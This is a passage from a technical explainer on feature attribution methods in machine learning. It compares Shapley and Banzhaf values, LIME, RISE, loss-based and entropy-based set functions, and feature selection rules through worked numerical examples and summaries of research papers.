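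*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) goes further and calls SHAP's use of averages a flaw. One of its examples is a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x2 = 0 and 1.5 if x2 = 1. All four inputs are equally likely. For the input (1,1), x1 guarantees the output and x2 cannot change it. But the average prediction is 0.75 if we know neither feature, 1 if we know only that x1 = 1, and 1.25 if we know only that x2 = 1. Adding x1 raises the average by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0, while x2 gets 0.25.

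Their alternative replaces the average with 1 if the kept features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then gives all the credit to x1.

The arithmetic is correct, but whether it exposes a flaw depends on the question being asked. Averages measure how far a feature moves the expected output, and x1 does move it in opposite directions. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it is zero for a feature that belongs to some minimal guarantee, or nonzero for a feature that belongs to none. Worst-case removal meets that standard by design. Someone who needs to know which facts are enough to settle a decision has good reason to prefer it, but the example does not show that averages measure changes in the expected output incorrectly.

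The choice affects feature rankings in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool with SHAP on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both, and measured how well the top-ranked features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They describe the results as showing essentially no correlation, though this description fits the digits result better than the iris result.

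For complex models, the tool cannot check every possible input, so it checks only a sample, which weakens the guarantee considerably. If the explained input is the only one in the sample that matches the kept values, the set passes without being tested on any other input.

The strict rule has the opposite weakness, since a single rare exception disqualifies a set of features. Critics object that explanations can grow too large to be informative. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) analyzes a softer version in which the class must stay the same with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 recovers the strict rule if every input has some chance of occurring. When δ is below 1, keeping an additional feature can lower the probability, which makes minimal sets much harder to find.

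The softer version also makes the choice of distribution matter again. In the two-feature model, x2 = 1 gives a high output with probability 0.9 under conditional removal and 0.5 under marginal removal. With δ = 0.9, x2 alone is therefore a sufficient explanation under the conditional distribution but not under the marginal one.

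## The second choice: which model behavior is tracked

Once *F* can predict from any subset of features, an analyst must choose which quantity to track as the available features change. For the input (1,1) of the two-feature model, marginal removal gives predictions of 5.8 with no features, 10 with x1, 6 with x2 and 12 with both. The set function *u* can be these predictions themselves or a loss computed from them, and the two choices give very different scores.

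Covert and colleagues point out that removal can be used to explain a hidden layer of a network, or any other function that accepts missing inputs, but the 26 methods on their list use six set functions.

### Six set functions

| Behavior | Set function | A method that tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $u_x(S) = F(x_S)$ | Occlusion |
| Prediction loss | $v_{xy}(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y)$ | LossSHAP |
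| Prediction mean loss | $v_x(S) = -\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid x}[\ell(F(x_S), Y)]$ | INVASE |
| Dataset loss | $v(S) = -\mathbb{E}_{XY}[\ell(F(X_S), Y)]$ | SAGE |
| Prediction loss against the model's output | $w_x(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), F(x))$ | REAL-X |
| Dataset loss against the model's output | $w(S) = -\mathbb{E}_X[\ell(F(X_S), F(X))]$ | Shapley Effects |

Here ℓ is a loss such as squared error, *y* is the true label, and 𝔼 stands for an average. The minus signs make the value rise as the error falls.

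Tracking the prediction shows which features push the output up or down, while tracking the loss shows whether they push it towards the actual label. LossSHAP, a variant of SHAP, tracks the loss for one input and its actual label. INVASE averages the loss over all the labels that could have occurred for that input, since two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. SAGE averages the loss over the whole dataset and so measures the model's performance. REAL-X and Shapley Effects replace the label with the model's prediction from all the features, so they measure how well a subset of features reproduces that prediction, whether or not it is correct.

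All six start from the prediction. Applying a loss to it gives the two local loss functions, and averaging those gives the rest:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{xy}(S) &= -\ell(u_x(S),\, y) & w_x(S) &= -\ell(u_x(S),\, u_x(D))\\
v_x(S) &= \mathbb{E}_{Y\mid x}[v_{xY}(S)] & w(S) &= \mathbb{E}_X[w_X(S)]\\
v(S) &= \mathbb{E}_{XY}[v_{XY}(S)]
\end{aligned}
$$

*D* is the set of all features.

### The same four predictions under different losses

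Suppose the true label for the input (1,1) is 6, so the model's prediction of 12 is too high. If value is measured by negative squared error, the prediction from x1 alone has a value of −(10 − 6)² = −16, and the full prediction has −(12 − 6)² = −36. The table gives the Shapley values for this case and three others, all computed from the same four predictions.

| Behavior | Keep nothing | Keep x1 | Keep x2 | Keep both | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
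|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 5.8 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Loss, label 6 | −0.04 | −16 | 0 | −36 | −25.98 | −9.98 |
| Loss, label 18 | −148.84 | −64 | −144 | −36 | 96.42 | 16.42 |
| Loss against the output, 12 | −38.44 | −4 | −36 | 0 | 35.22 | 3.22 |

With a label of 6, x1 changes the value by −15.96 when it enters first and by −36 when it enters second, which averages to −25.98. For x2 the changes are +0.04 and −20, which average to −9.98. Both features raise the prediction, but both count as harmful when the analyst tracks the loss, because the average prediction of 5.8, used before either feature enters, is already close to this label, partly by luck. A negative score for one input is no reason to drop the feature from the model.

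With a label of 18, the same increase in the prediction reduces the loss, and both scores turn positive. If inputs like this one have a label of 6 half the time and 18 the other half, INVASE's set function gives the average of the two rows, 35.22 and 3.22. The loss against the model's own output gives the same scores because the model predicts 12, which is also the average label. With squared error, the expected loss is the squared distance from the prediction to the average label, plus the variance of the labels. The variance is the same for every subset, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from another. For a model that is wrong on average, the two behaviors would give different scores.

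Which loss an analyst can use depends on whether they know the label. An analyst investigating a wrong prediction has the label and needs it, but one explaining a loan decision to an applicant has no label, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant would repay.

The step from one input to a dataset explains why SAGE scores are averages of LossSHAP scores. Suppose now that every label equals the model's output. The local scores of x1 are then 35.22 at (1,1), 8.42 at (1,0), 34.82 at (0,1) and 24.82 at (0,0). Weighting each by its share of cases gives

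$$0.45(35.22) + 0.05(8.42) + 0.05(34.82) + 0.45(24.82) = 29.18$$

We can also average the loss first. The dataset loss then has the values −34.36, −2, −26 and 0, and x1 again scores (32.36 + 26)/2 = 29.18. The order makes no difference because a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between values of *u*. The same holds for removing one feature at a time, but not for feature selection, because we can't average the best subsets for individual inputs into the best subset for the dataset.

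Averaging also hides cases where a feature's local score has the opposite sign. The dataset score of x2 is 5.18, but its local score is negative at (1,0) and (0,1), which together make up 10% of cases. The average has to be over loss scores, because SHAP's scores for a prediction add up to that prediction minus the average prediction, and so sum to zero over a whole dataset.

### What the values measure in bits

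Squared error gives scores in squared units, which are awkward to interpret. For classifiers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct class. Covert and colleagues show that, with this loss, each set function corresponds to a quantity from probability or information theory.

Suppose a model predicts a disease from a single feature, a test result. The disease affects 10% of patients, and 20% test positive. Of those who test positive, 40% are ill, and of those who test negative, 2.5% are. A model that matches these rates gives an ill patient a 10% chance of illness without the test result and 40% after a positive one. The prediction loss falls by log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. This reduction is the pointwise mutual information between the result and the outcome, which measures how much less surprising the outcome becomes once the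 result is known. For a healthy patient who tests positive, it is log₂(0.6/0.9) = −0.58 bits, because the result lowers the predicted probability of the true outcome.

INVASE's set function averages over the two possible outcomes after a positive result, 40% ill and 60% healthy, which gives 0.45 bits. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chances of illness with and without the result, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaging over all patients, including those who test negative, gives 0.14 bits, the mutual information between test and disease. The same test therefore gets a value of 2, −0.58, 0.45 or 0.14 bits, depending on the behavior and the patient.

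| Behavior | What the value measures, up to a constant | Needs an optimal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Probability of the class given the kept features | Yes |
| Prediction loss | Pointwise mutual information with the label | Yes |
| Prediction mean loss | Minus the KL divergence between the label's distribution given all features and given the kept ones | Yes |
| Dataset loss | Mutual information with the label | Yes |
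| Prediction loss against the output | Minus the KL divergence between the full and the partial output | No |
| Dataset loss against the output | Mutual information with the model's output | No |

Every row requires conditional removal, because under any other rule the partial prediction is generally not the average output for inputs that share the kept features.

The four readings about the label also require an optimal model, one that outputs the true probability of each class, which no real model does. Covert and colleagues accept the readings as approximations because standard training pushes models towards those probabilities. That is reasonable for a good model, but people often use explanations because they suspect the model is bad. If a model ignores an informative column that is unrelated to the others, the column's score for dataset loss is zero even though its mutual information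 with the label is not. The score correctly describes the model, but it would be a mistake to read it as the column's information about the label.

### Which output, on which scale

A classifier's prediction can be expressed as a probability p or as its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the software's default often determines which one is used. Suppose adding feature A moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding feature B then moves it to 0.99. A contributes more than B on the probability scale (0.40 versus 0.09) but slightly less on the log-odds scale (2.2 versus 2.4). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows the same effect in summary charts of a real model, where the order of the important features changes with the scale.

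In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) find that the signs can change too. They study models that convert a weighted sum of features into a probability, which a bank can then use to accept or reject an applicant. For example, a model might compute 1 + x1 + x2 and convert the sum into a probability with a normal curve. The features are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. For an applicant who is average on both, each feature scores 0 for the sum. Kumar and Chandran's formulas give x1 and x2 scores of 0.135 and 0.048 for the probability, and 0.239 and 0.089 for the decision if the bank accepts every applicant with a sum of 0 or more.

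Learning that x1 is average raises the expected probability because it rules out both very low and very high values. The probability curve flattens near 1, so the low values would have lowered the probability more than the high ones would have raised it. A further problem with the decision scale is that a tiny change in an applicant near the cutoff can make the scores jump.

With more than two classes, the analyst also has to choose whether to explain the score of one class or a contrast between classes. An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 5 for "passenger car" (the railway kind) and 3 for "locomotive", and hiding one patch lowers these to 4 and 0. The patch raises the logit for "passenger car" by 1, but it raises the logit for "locomotive"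 by 3. If these are the only two classes, the patch therefore lowers the probability of "passenger car" from 98% to 88%. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses this pair of classes to argue that an explanation has to specify the quantity it explains.

For methods based on gradients, the difference has an exact form. Differentiating the softmax function shows that the gradient of the probability of class *t* is proportional to

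$$\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s$$

where the *y* are logits and α_s is the share of class *s* in the probability left over for classes other than *t*. An explanation of the probability is therefore already a contrast, weighted towards the closest rivals, and an explanation of the logit is not. Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated their experiments.

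When they adjusted pixels along the logit's gradient, the logit rose but accuracy did not. Adjusting them along the weighted contrast raised both the probability and the accuracy. In another test, they took bird photographs with a strong runner-up class and blurred everything except the regions that counted in favor of the runner-up. The runner-up's average share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with regions chosen from the logit, and to 0.759 with regions chosen from the probability. The numbers closely matched the original study's, but the heatmaps did not look the same.

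The choice between explaining logits and explaining probabilities may matter less for classifiers with many classes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the two kinds of explanation grow more alike as the number of classes increases.

An analyst can also specify the class to compare against. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) tracks the logit of one class minus the logit of another, so a positive score favors the target class and a negative one favors the alternative. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort the questions saliency maps are used to answer along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and the granularity is either a single class or a group ("Why dog?"). Fur texture might help distinguish a husky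 from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so a heatmap is easy to misread if its question isn't stated.

Elisha and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods with four new metrics, each of which blacks out the highlighted pixels and measures changes in the relevant probabilities. Scores were higher for questions about groups than for questions about classes. With ResNet-50 on the ImageNet image collection, the best method scored 46.17 for "why this group?" and 5.38 for "why this class and not the rest of its group?". They conclude that groups are easier to explain. This is plausible, but each metric has its own formula, so the gap in scores is weak evidence for it. Their pointwise questions also depend on alternatives, because the metrics use softmax probabilities. The probability of "husky" can fall just because the logit for "shih-tzu" has risen.

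### How sure the model is

A feature can affect how uncertain a prediction is without changing the prediction itself. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome drawn from a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so X gets all the credit, even though Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

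Watson and colleagues track entropy instead, which measures uncertainty in bits and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In the disease example, entropy rises from 0.47 bits before the test to 0.97 bits after a positive result, since a 40% chance of illness is close to a coin flip. The result is informative, but it leaves the doctor less certain. A score based on entropy is therefore positive for features that add uncertainty. Unlike LossSHAP, it can be computed without labels. They mention online advertising, where an advertisement may not lead to a purchase until a week later, but a company wants to know now why its model's predictions have become less certain.

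One can average the predictions over the missing features and take the entropy of the result, or take the entropy of each prediction and then average. For the test, the starting point is 0.47 bits if the predictions are averaged first and 0.33 bits if the entropies are averaged, so a positive result adds 0.50 or 0.64 bits respectively. Watson and colleagues averaged the entropies in their experiments, which compares each case with the typical uncertainty across the population.

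Their clearest evidence comes from artificial data with ten features, where five affected only the outcome's average and the other five only its variance. The scores for each quantity clustered around zero for the five features that did not affect it. In four real datasets, they added a little noise to one feature of the test data, and that feature received large scores. Their other examples are harder to judge. In a film review, the words "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained" raised the uncertainty of a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. This makes sense, but there is no known right answer to check it against.

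When a model predicts several things at once, such as demand for each hour of the next day, tracking the entropy of each output separately can miss a feature's effect. For example, a feature might determine whether two coins land independently or always match. Each coin has one bit of entropy either way, but the pair has two bits if the coins are independent and one if they match. Tracking each coin separately therefore gives this feature a score of zero. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tracking three quantities: the entropy of each output alone, the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and the entropy of all outputs together. The scores for each output given the earlier ones add up to the joint score. The joint score equals the sum of the separate scores minus the feature's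 effect on the dependence between outputs.

They applied this to a model that forecast bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. reduced the overall uncertainty but made the blocks much more dependent on each other. They also compared forecasts of electricity use from DeepAR, a network that predicts one step at a time, and Chronos, a general-purpose model for time series. The two were about equally accurate, but dependence between hours made up a much larger part of the scores for Chronos. The size of this difference is uncertain because two ways of estimating the entropies disagreed substantially for Chronos.

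### Outputs that have no names

Many models produce no label or forecast. An encoder, for example, turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that other programs use for searching or grouping. No single number in the list has a known meaning. A removal method needs one quantity to track, so someone has to construct one.

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the inner product of the original embedding with the embedding of the altered input. If an image has the embedding (3, 0, 1), its inner product with itself is 10. If hiding a patch changes the embedding to (1, 2, 1), the inner product drops to 4, and the patch scores 6 under one-at-a-time removal. The change in the middle number from 0 to 2 doesn't affect the score because that number is multiplied by the 0 in the original embedding.

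They used the idea to compare four encoders for handwritten digits, three trained to restore or reproduce images and one trained to classify them. The correlations between their heatmaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so encoders trained for different tasks depended on noticeably different pixels. The classifier's heatmaps differed from those of the other three no more than those three differed from each other.

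In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) object to tracking only similarity to the original embedding, because a feature can increase it in ways that mean nothing to a person, for instance by moving the embedding away from noise. In their method, the user supplies a corpus, such as pictures of dogs, and a foil, such as a random sample of other pictures. The method tracks the embedding's average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil. Because the user can choose any corpus, this also works for classes that the model was not trained to predict.

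Lin and colleagues combined the new quantity, the contrast, with existing attribution methods, including RISE. They restored the highest-scoring pixels of a blurred image first and measured how quickly a classifier working from the embeddings recognized the class of the corpus. On X-rays of bones and joints, using a gradient method, the score rose from 0.631 for similarity to the original to 0.807 for the contrast. On small everyday photographs, it fell slightly, from 0.403 to 0.386. They also report that the contrast did best on every dataset when they measured success by the contrast itself, but an explanation should do well when tested on the quantity it explains.

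## The third choice: how the effects are summarized

Once the tracked behavior has a value for every subset of features, the summary decides which of those values count and how much.

The 26 methods that Covert and colleagues list use five rules that score features and three kinds of rule that select them. The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value from the study of voting, is also a scoring rule, but none of the 26 methods uses it.

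### Six ways to score a feature

In these formulas *D* is the set of all *d* features, and |S| is the number of features in the subset *S*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Remove one:}\quad & a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})\\
\text{Include one:}\quad & a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)\\
\text{Mean when included:}\quad & a_i = \text{average of } u(S) \text{ over the subsets } S \text{ that contain } i\\
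\text{Shapley value:}\quad & a_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]\\
\text{Banzhaf value:}\quad & a_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]\\
\text{Additive model:}\quad & \min_{a_0,\dots,a_d}\ \sum_{S \subseteq D}\pi(S)\Big(a_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i - u(S)\Big)^2 + \Omega(a_1,\dots,a_d)
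\end{aligned}
$$

The difference in square brackets is the marginal contribution of feature *i* to the subset *S*. Methods that remove one feature at a time use only its contribution to the set of all other features, and methods that include one at a time use only its contribution to the empty set. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average a feature's contributions to all subsets of the other features and differ only in the weights.

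With three features, for example, feature 1 can join four subsets: the empty set, {2}, {3} and {2,3}. The Banzhaf value gives each a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value averages over orders, and feature 1 comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. With two features, feature 1 can join only two subsets, each with a weight of 1/2 under both rules, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same.

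RISE uses the mean when included, and LIME uses the additive model. LIME fits one coefficient per feature so that the coefficients of the features present add up to a value close to *u*. The weighting π sets how much each subset counts in the fit, and Ω is an optional penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

### Twelve explanations of one prediction

The table shows four of the rules applied to the input (1,1), with the prediction as the tracked behavior. Each cell gives the scores of x1 and x2.

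| Removal | Remove one | Include one | Shapley (= Banzhaf) | Mean when included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (12, 4) | (8, 0) | (10, 2) | (10, 6) |
| Marginal | (6, 2) | (4.2, 0.2) | (5.1, 1.1) | (11, 9) |
| Conditional | (1.2, 0.4) | (5.8, 5.0) | (3.5, 2.7) | (11.8, 11.4) |

In the first column the scores shrink by a factor of ten from top to bottom, but x1 always gets three times as much as x2. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 12, and changing x2 lowers it by 4. Each feature's score is its drop multiplied by the chance that the replacement value is 0, which is 1 for replacement with zeros, 0.5 for marginal removal and 0.1 for conditional removal. A chart of the scores as percentages would look the same under all three removal rules.

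In the second column, x2 goes from no credit to almost as much as x1. Under conditional removal, either feature alone nearly determines the prediction, because the other can be inferred from it. Each feature therefore adds a lot when it comes first (5.8 and 5.0) and very little when it comes last (1.2 and 0.4). An analyst who saw only the last two numbers might conclude that the model hardly uses its inputs.

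The zeros row shows what happens to the 4 that appears only when both features are 1. Including one feature alone leaves the 4 out, removing one feature counts it in full for both, and the Shapley value gives each feature half. Fumagalli and colleagues call these the pure, full and partial effects, respectively.

In each row, the gap between x1 and x2 is the same across the first three columns: 8 for zeros, 4 for marginal removal and 0.8 for conditional removal. With two features, all three summaries give a gap of *u*({1}) − *u*({2}), so changing the summary shifts both scores by the same amount, and only the removal rule can change the gap. This no longer holds with more than two features, where the summary can reverse a ranking, as it did for variables 6 and 8 in Breiman's diabetes data.

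### Why RISE's scores are not contributions

The last column looks different from the others. Its scores are large, and under conditional removal they are almost equal. The Banzhaf value can be written as a difference between two averages: the mean of *u* over subsets with the feature, minus the mean over subsets without it. RISE computes the first average and leaves out the second. If every subset is equally likely, as in RISE's own experiments, some algebra gives

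$$\text{mean when included} = \text{mean of } u \text{ over all subsets} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{Banzhaf value}$$

For marginal removal, the mean of the four values (5.8, 10, 6 and 12) is 8.45. Adding half of each feature's Banzhaf value (5.1 and 1.1) gives RISE scores of 11 and 9. RISE's score is thus half the Banzhaf value plus a constant that doesn't depend on the feature. A third feature that the model ignored and that was unrelated to the others would score 8.45.

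The constant is the same for every feature, so exact RISE scores rank features in the same order as Banzhaf values, and a heatmap that shows only relative brightness loses nothing. But the constant can change the size and sign of a score, so a positive score does not mean that the feature raised the output. When Covert and colleagues explained income predictions for 256 people with several summaries, the mean when included was far from all the others, while Shapley values were fairly close to Banzhaf values and to the two one-feature rules. They measured closeness by the distance between scores, so the constant must account for part of that gap.

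### One regression, four rules

LIME appears to work on a different principle, since it fits a model where the others average differences. Covert and colleagues show that, with no penalty, the fit reproduces four of the other rules exactly. Only the weighting has to change:

| Weight π(S) of a subset | Resulting scores |
|---|---|
| 1 if at most one feature is missing, otherwise 0 | Remove one |
| 1 if at most one feature is present, otherwise 0 | Include one |
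| 1 for every subset | Banzhaf value |
| $\dfrac{d-1}{\binom{d}{\lvert S\rvert}\,\lvert S\rvert\,(d-\lvert S\rvert)}$ | Shapley value |

The results for the Banzhaf and Shapley values come from earlier work in game theory, and Lundberg and Lee had already used the Shapley weighting to build KernelSHAP. The other two results were new for LIME.

An additive model of two features has three parameters: a constant and one coefficient per feature. It cannot match all four marginal values (5.8, 10, 6 and 12), because x1 adds 4.2 on its own and 6 when x2 is present.

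- With weight only on the subsets with at most one feature present, the model matches 5.8, 10 and 6 exactly. The coefficients are 4.2 and 0.2, and the model predicts 10.2 for the full input instead of 12, an error that costs nothing.
- With weight only on the subsets with at most one feature missing, it matches 10, 6 and 12. The coefficients are 6 and 2, and the error moves to the empty set, where the model predicts 4 instead of 5.8.
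- With equal weights, the model spreads the error so that it misses each value by 0.45. The coefficients are 5.1 and 1.1.
- The Shapley weight is infinite for the empty set and the full input, since the denominator is zero there. The model must match 5.8 and 12, so its coefficients have to sum to 6.2. It misses the two values in between by 0.9 each, and the coefficients are again 5.1 and 1.1.

With more features, the Shapley weighting favors very small and very large subsets. For ten features, each subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and each subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

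LIME's defaults match none of the four rows, because LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original input and usually adds a penalty. An analyst who changes the weighting may therefore be switching to a different summary, even though the software presents the weighting as a tuning parameter.

### Naming features instead of scoring them

Selection methods return a set of features, *S\**. Some look for a small set that keeps the output high by itself, and they balance size against value in different ways. Minimal Image Representation looks for the smallest set that reaches a threshold *t*. L2X and Extremal Perturbations, a successor of Meaningful Perturbations, fix the size at *k* and look for the best set of that size. INVASE, REAL-X and FIDO-CA charge a price λ for each feature:

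$$S^* = \arg\max_S\; u(S) - \lambda |S|$$

Meaningful Perturbations works from the opposite end and looks for a small set whose removal destroys the output:

$$S^* = \arg\min_S\; u(D \setminus S) + \lambda |S|$$

The Masking Model method, which trains a network to produce masks for images, does both at once. It divides the features so that the selected part gives a high value and the rest a low one, with γ as the weight on the second goal:

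$$S^* = \arg\max_S\; u(S) - \gamma\, u(D \setminus S) - \lambda |S|$$

The earlier smoke detector example shows how the goals differ. Either detector alone keeps the alarm on, so the smallest set that preserves the output contains just one detector, and it could be either. Silencing the alarm requires disconnecting both, so the smallest set whose removal changes the output contains two. The combined rule also selects both if the penalty per feature is below 1 and γ is 1. Covert and colleagues warn that selection can pick one member of a group of correlated features and mislead the user about the rest. The example suggests that this danger comes mainly from rules that seek the smallest set that preserves the output.

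The selected features also depend on λ, the penalty for each feature included. With the marginal values of the two-feature model, maximizing *u*(S) − λ|S| selects both features if λ is below 2, only x1 if λ is between 2 and 4.2, and nothing if λ is higher. Minimizing *u*(D∖S) + λ|S| selects only x1 if λ is between 0.2 and 6, so at λ = 5 it selects x1 while the first rule selects nothing.

If *u* is the loss over a whole dataset, the first kind of rule becomes ordinary feature selection, which statisticians use to decide which columns a model needs.

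Cooperative game theory has a concept that covers all of these rules. In that field the features are players, *u*(S) is what a group of players can earn by working together, and *z* is a list of proposed payments. The excess of a group is what it could earn minus what its members would be paid:

$$e(S, z) = u(S) - \sum_{i \in S} z_i$$

A group with a high excess has reason to be dissatisfied and might leave. Suppose every player is offered the same payment λ. The excess is then *u*(S) − λ|S|, which is exactly the quantity that INVASE, REAL-X and FIDO-CA maximize. With payments of zero the excess is just *u*(S), which gives the rules with a fixed threshold or a fixed size. For Meaningful Perturbations, the excess of the features left over is

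$$u(D \setminus S) - \lambda(d - |S|) = u(D \setminus S) + \lambda|S| - \lambda d$$

The last term is the same for every *S*, so minimizing the excess of the remaining features selects the same features. The Masking Model rule maximizes the excess of the selected features minus γ times the excess of the remaining features, with a payment of λ/(1 + γ) per feature.

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that features cannot choose to leave a model. Translating the selection rules into game theory is still useful because it shows that they are variations on one problem. It does not identify a best rule, because the rules share some properties with the Shapley value, but too few to determine a unique method.

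### The axioms and the case for the Shapley value

The argument for the Shapley value rests on properties that a fair division should have. Covert and colleagues list five, which is more than the uniqueness proof needs:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to *u*(D) − *u*(∅), the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
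- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the scores for the sum of two set functions are the sums of the scores for each. If a model averages many decision trees, an analyst can explain the trees separately and average the results.
- **Marginalism:** if all marginal contributions are the same in two set functions, so are the scores.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. The Banzhaf value and the two one-feature rules satisfy all of them except efficiency, so the case for the Shapley value depends heavily on that axiom.

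*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which the effects do not add up to the predicted risk. QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and habits, gives a fictitious patient a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. Replacing one of her features at a time with a healthy woman's value gives effects of 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for heavy smoking, 11.3 for loss of appetite and −2.2 for body mass index. The total is 108 points, more than three times the risk. Each effect is correct as the amount the risk would fall without that one factor, but a patient who read the effects as shares of her risk would be badly misled.

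The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, which means that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature gets the sum of their scores. Suppose a model outputs 12 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a Shapley value of 4 and a Banzhaf value of 3. If an analyst merges two of them into a single column, the new column gets 6 under both rules. This matches the pair's combined Banzhaf value before the merger, but their combined Shapley value was 8, so Shapley credit depends on how the analyst divides the data into columns. However, the original Banzhaf values sum to only 9, so they are not efficient and leave 3 of the model's 12 unassigned.

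Covert and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation. It divides the whole effect among the features and, unlike removing one feature at a time, takes every combination into account. They acknowledge that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) argues for the Banzhaf value in tree models, and notes that researchers understand it less well than the Shapley value.

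### Are these the right axioms?

Critics accept the uniqueness proof but question its premises. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) groups the axioms into three and points out that for any two of them, some other rule satisfies both but not the third, so the Shapley value is unique only if all three are required. The paper argues that the Shapley value matches intuition for additive models, where a larger coefficient means a more important feature, but much less well for other models. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1. If either feature is missing, the average prediction is 0, so the two features share the output equally and each scores 0.5. The split would be equal for any other pair of numbers too. This is defensible because neither feature alone changes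 the average prediction, but it doesn't show the user what is special about this input.

*Feature Importance* (2023) asks why a feature's importance in a model should depend on all the smaller models that nobody intends to use, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The value is the average change from adding the feature, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. But no single experiment on the model would produce that number, whereas a remove-one score is the result of an experiment that anyone can repeat.

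The dummy axiom applies to *u*, not to the model, so a feature that the model ignores can still get a nonzero score. If *f* were 8x1, conditional removal would still give x2 a Shapley value of 1.6 at (1,1), because x2 carries information about x1. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same point about SAGE, where a feature is certain to get zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of all other features. This makes SAGE less useful for deciding which variables matter in science. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers like the one from Létoffé and colleagues, which gave a decisive feature a score of zero. None of these examples violates an axiom, so the axioms do not guarantee what many users think they do.

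### Should every subset size count equally?

Efficiency also determines how much each subset size counts. If we average a feature's marginal contributions separately for each subset size, we get *d* averages, Δ₁ to Δ_d. Δ₁ is the include-one score and Δ_d is the remove-one score. The Shapley value is the plain mean of these averages. The Banzhaf value weights them by the number of subsets of each size, so with twenty features, about 94% of its weight falls on contributions to subsets of 6 to 13 features.

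Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, object to the plain mean because some subset sizes may carry more signal than others. They would also drop efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to a fixed total. They argue that the total doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know which features come first, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged. This is right for rankings, but the total does matter to someone who reads the scores as amounts.

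They test a ranking by how quickly its top features recover the prediction. They add features from the highest score down, compute the expected output under conditional removal at each step, and sum the distances from the full prediction. With two features, the better ranking starts with the feature whose value alone gives an expected output closer to the full prediction.

The Shapley value can fail this test in simple cases. One of their models is 0.5x1 + x2, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For the input (1, 0), the output is 0.5. Knowing only x1, we would expect 1.1, which is off by 0.6. Knowing only x2, we would expect 0, which is off by 0.5. x2 is therefore more influential by the test, but the Shapley values are 0.8 for x1 and −0.3 for x2. The case is less damaging than it sounds, because we would also expect 0 without knowing either feature. The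 test ranks x2 higher because knowing it changes nothing, while knowing x1 moves the prediction in the right direction but overshoots.

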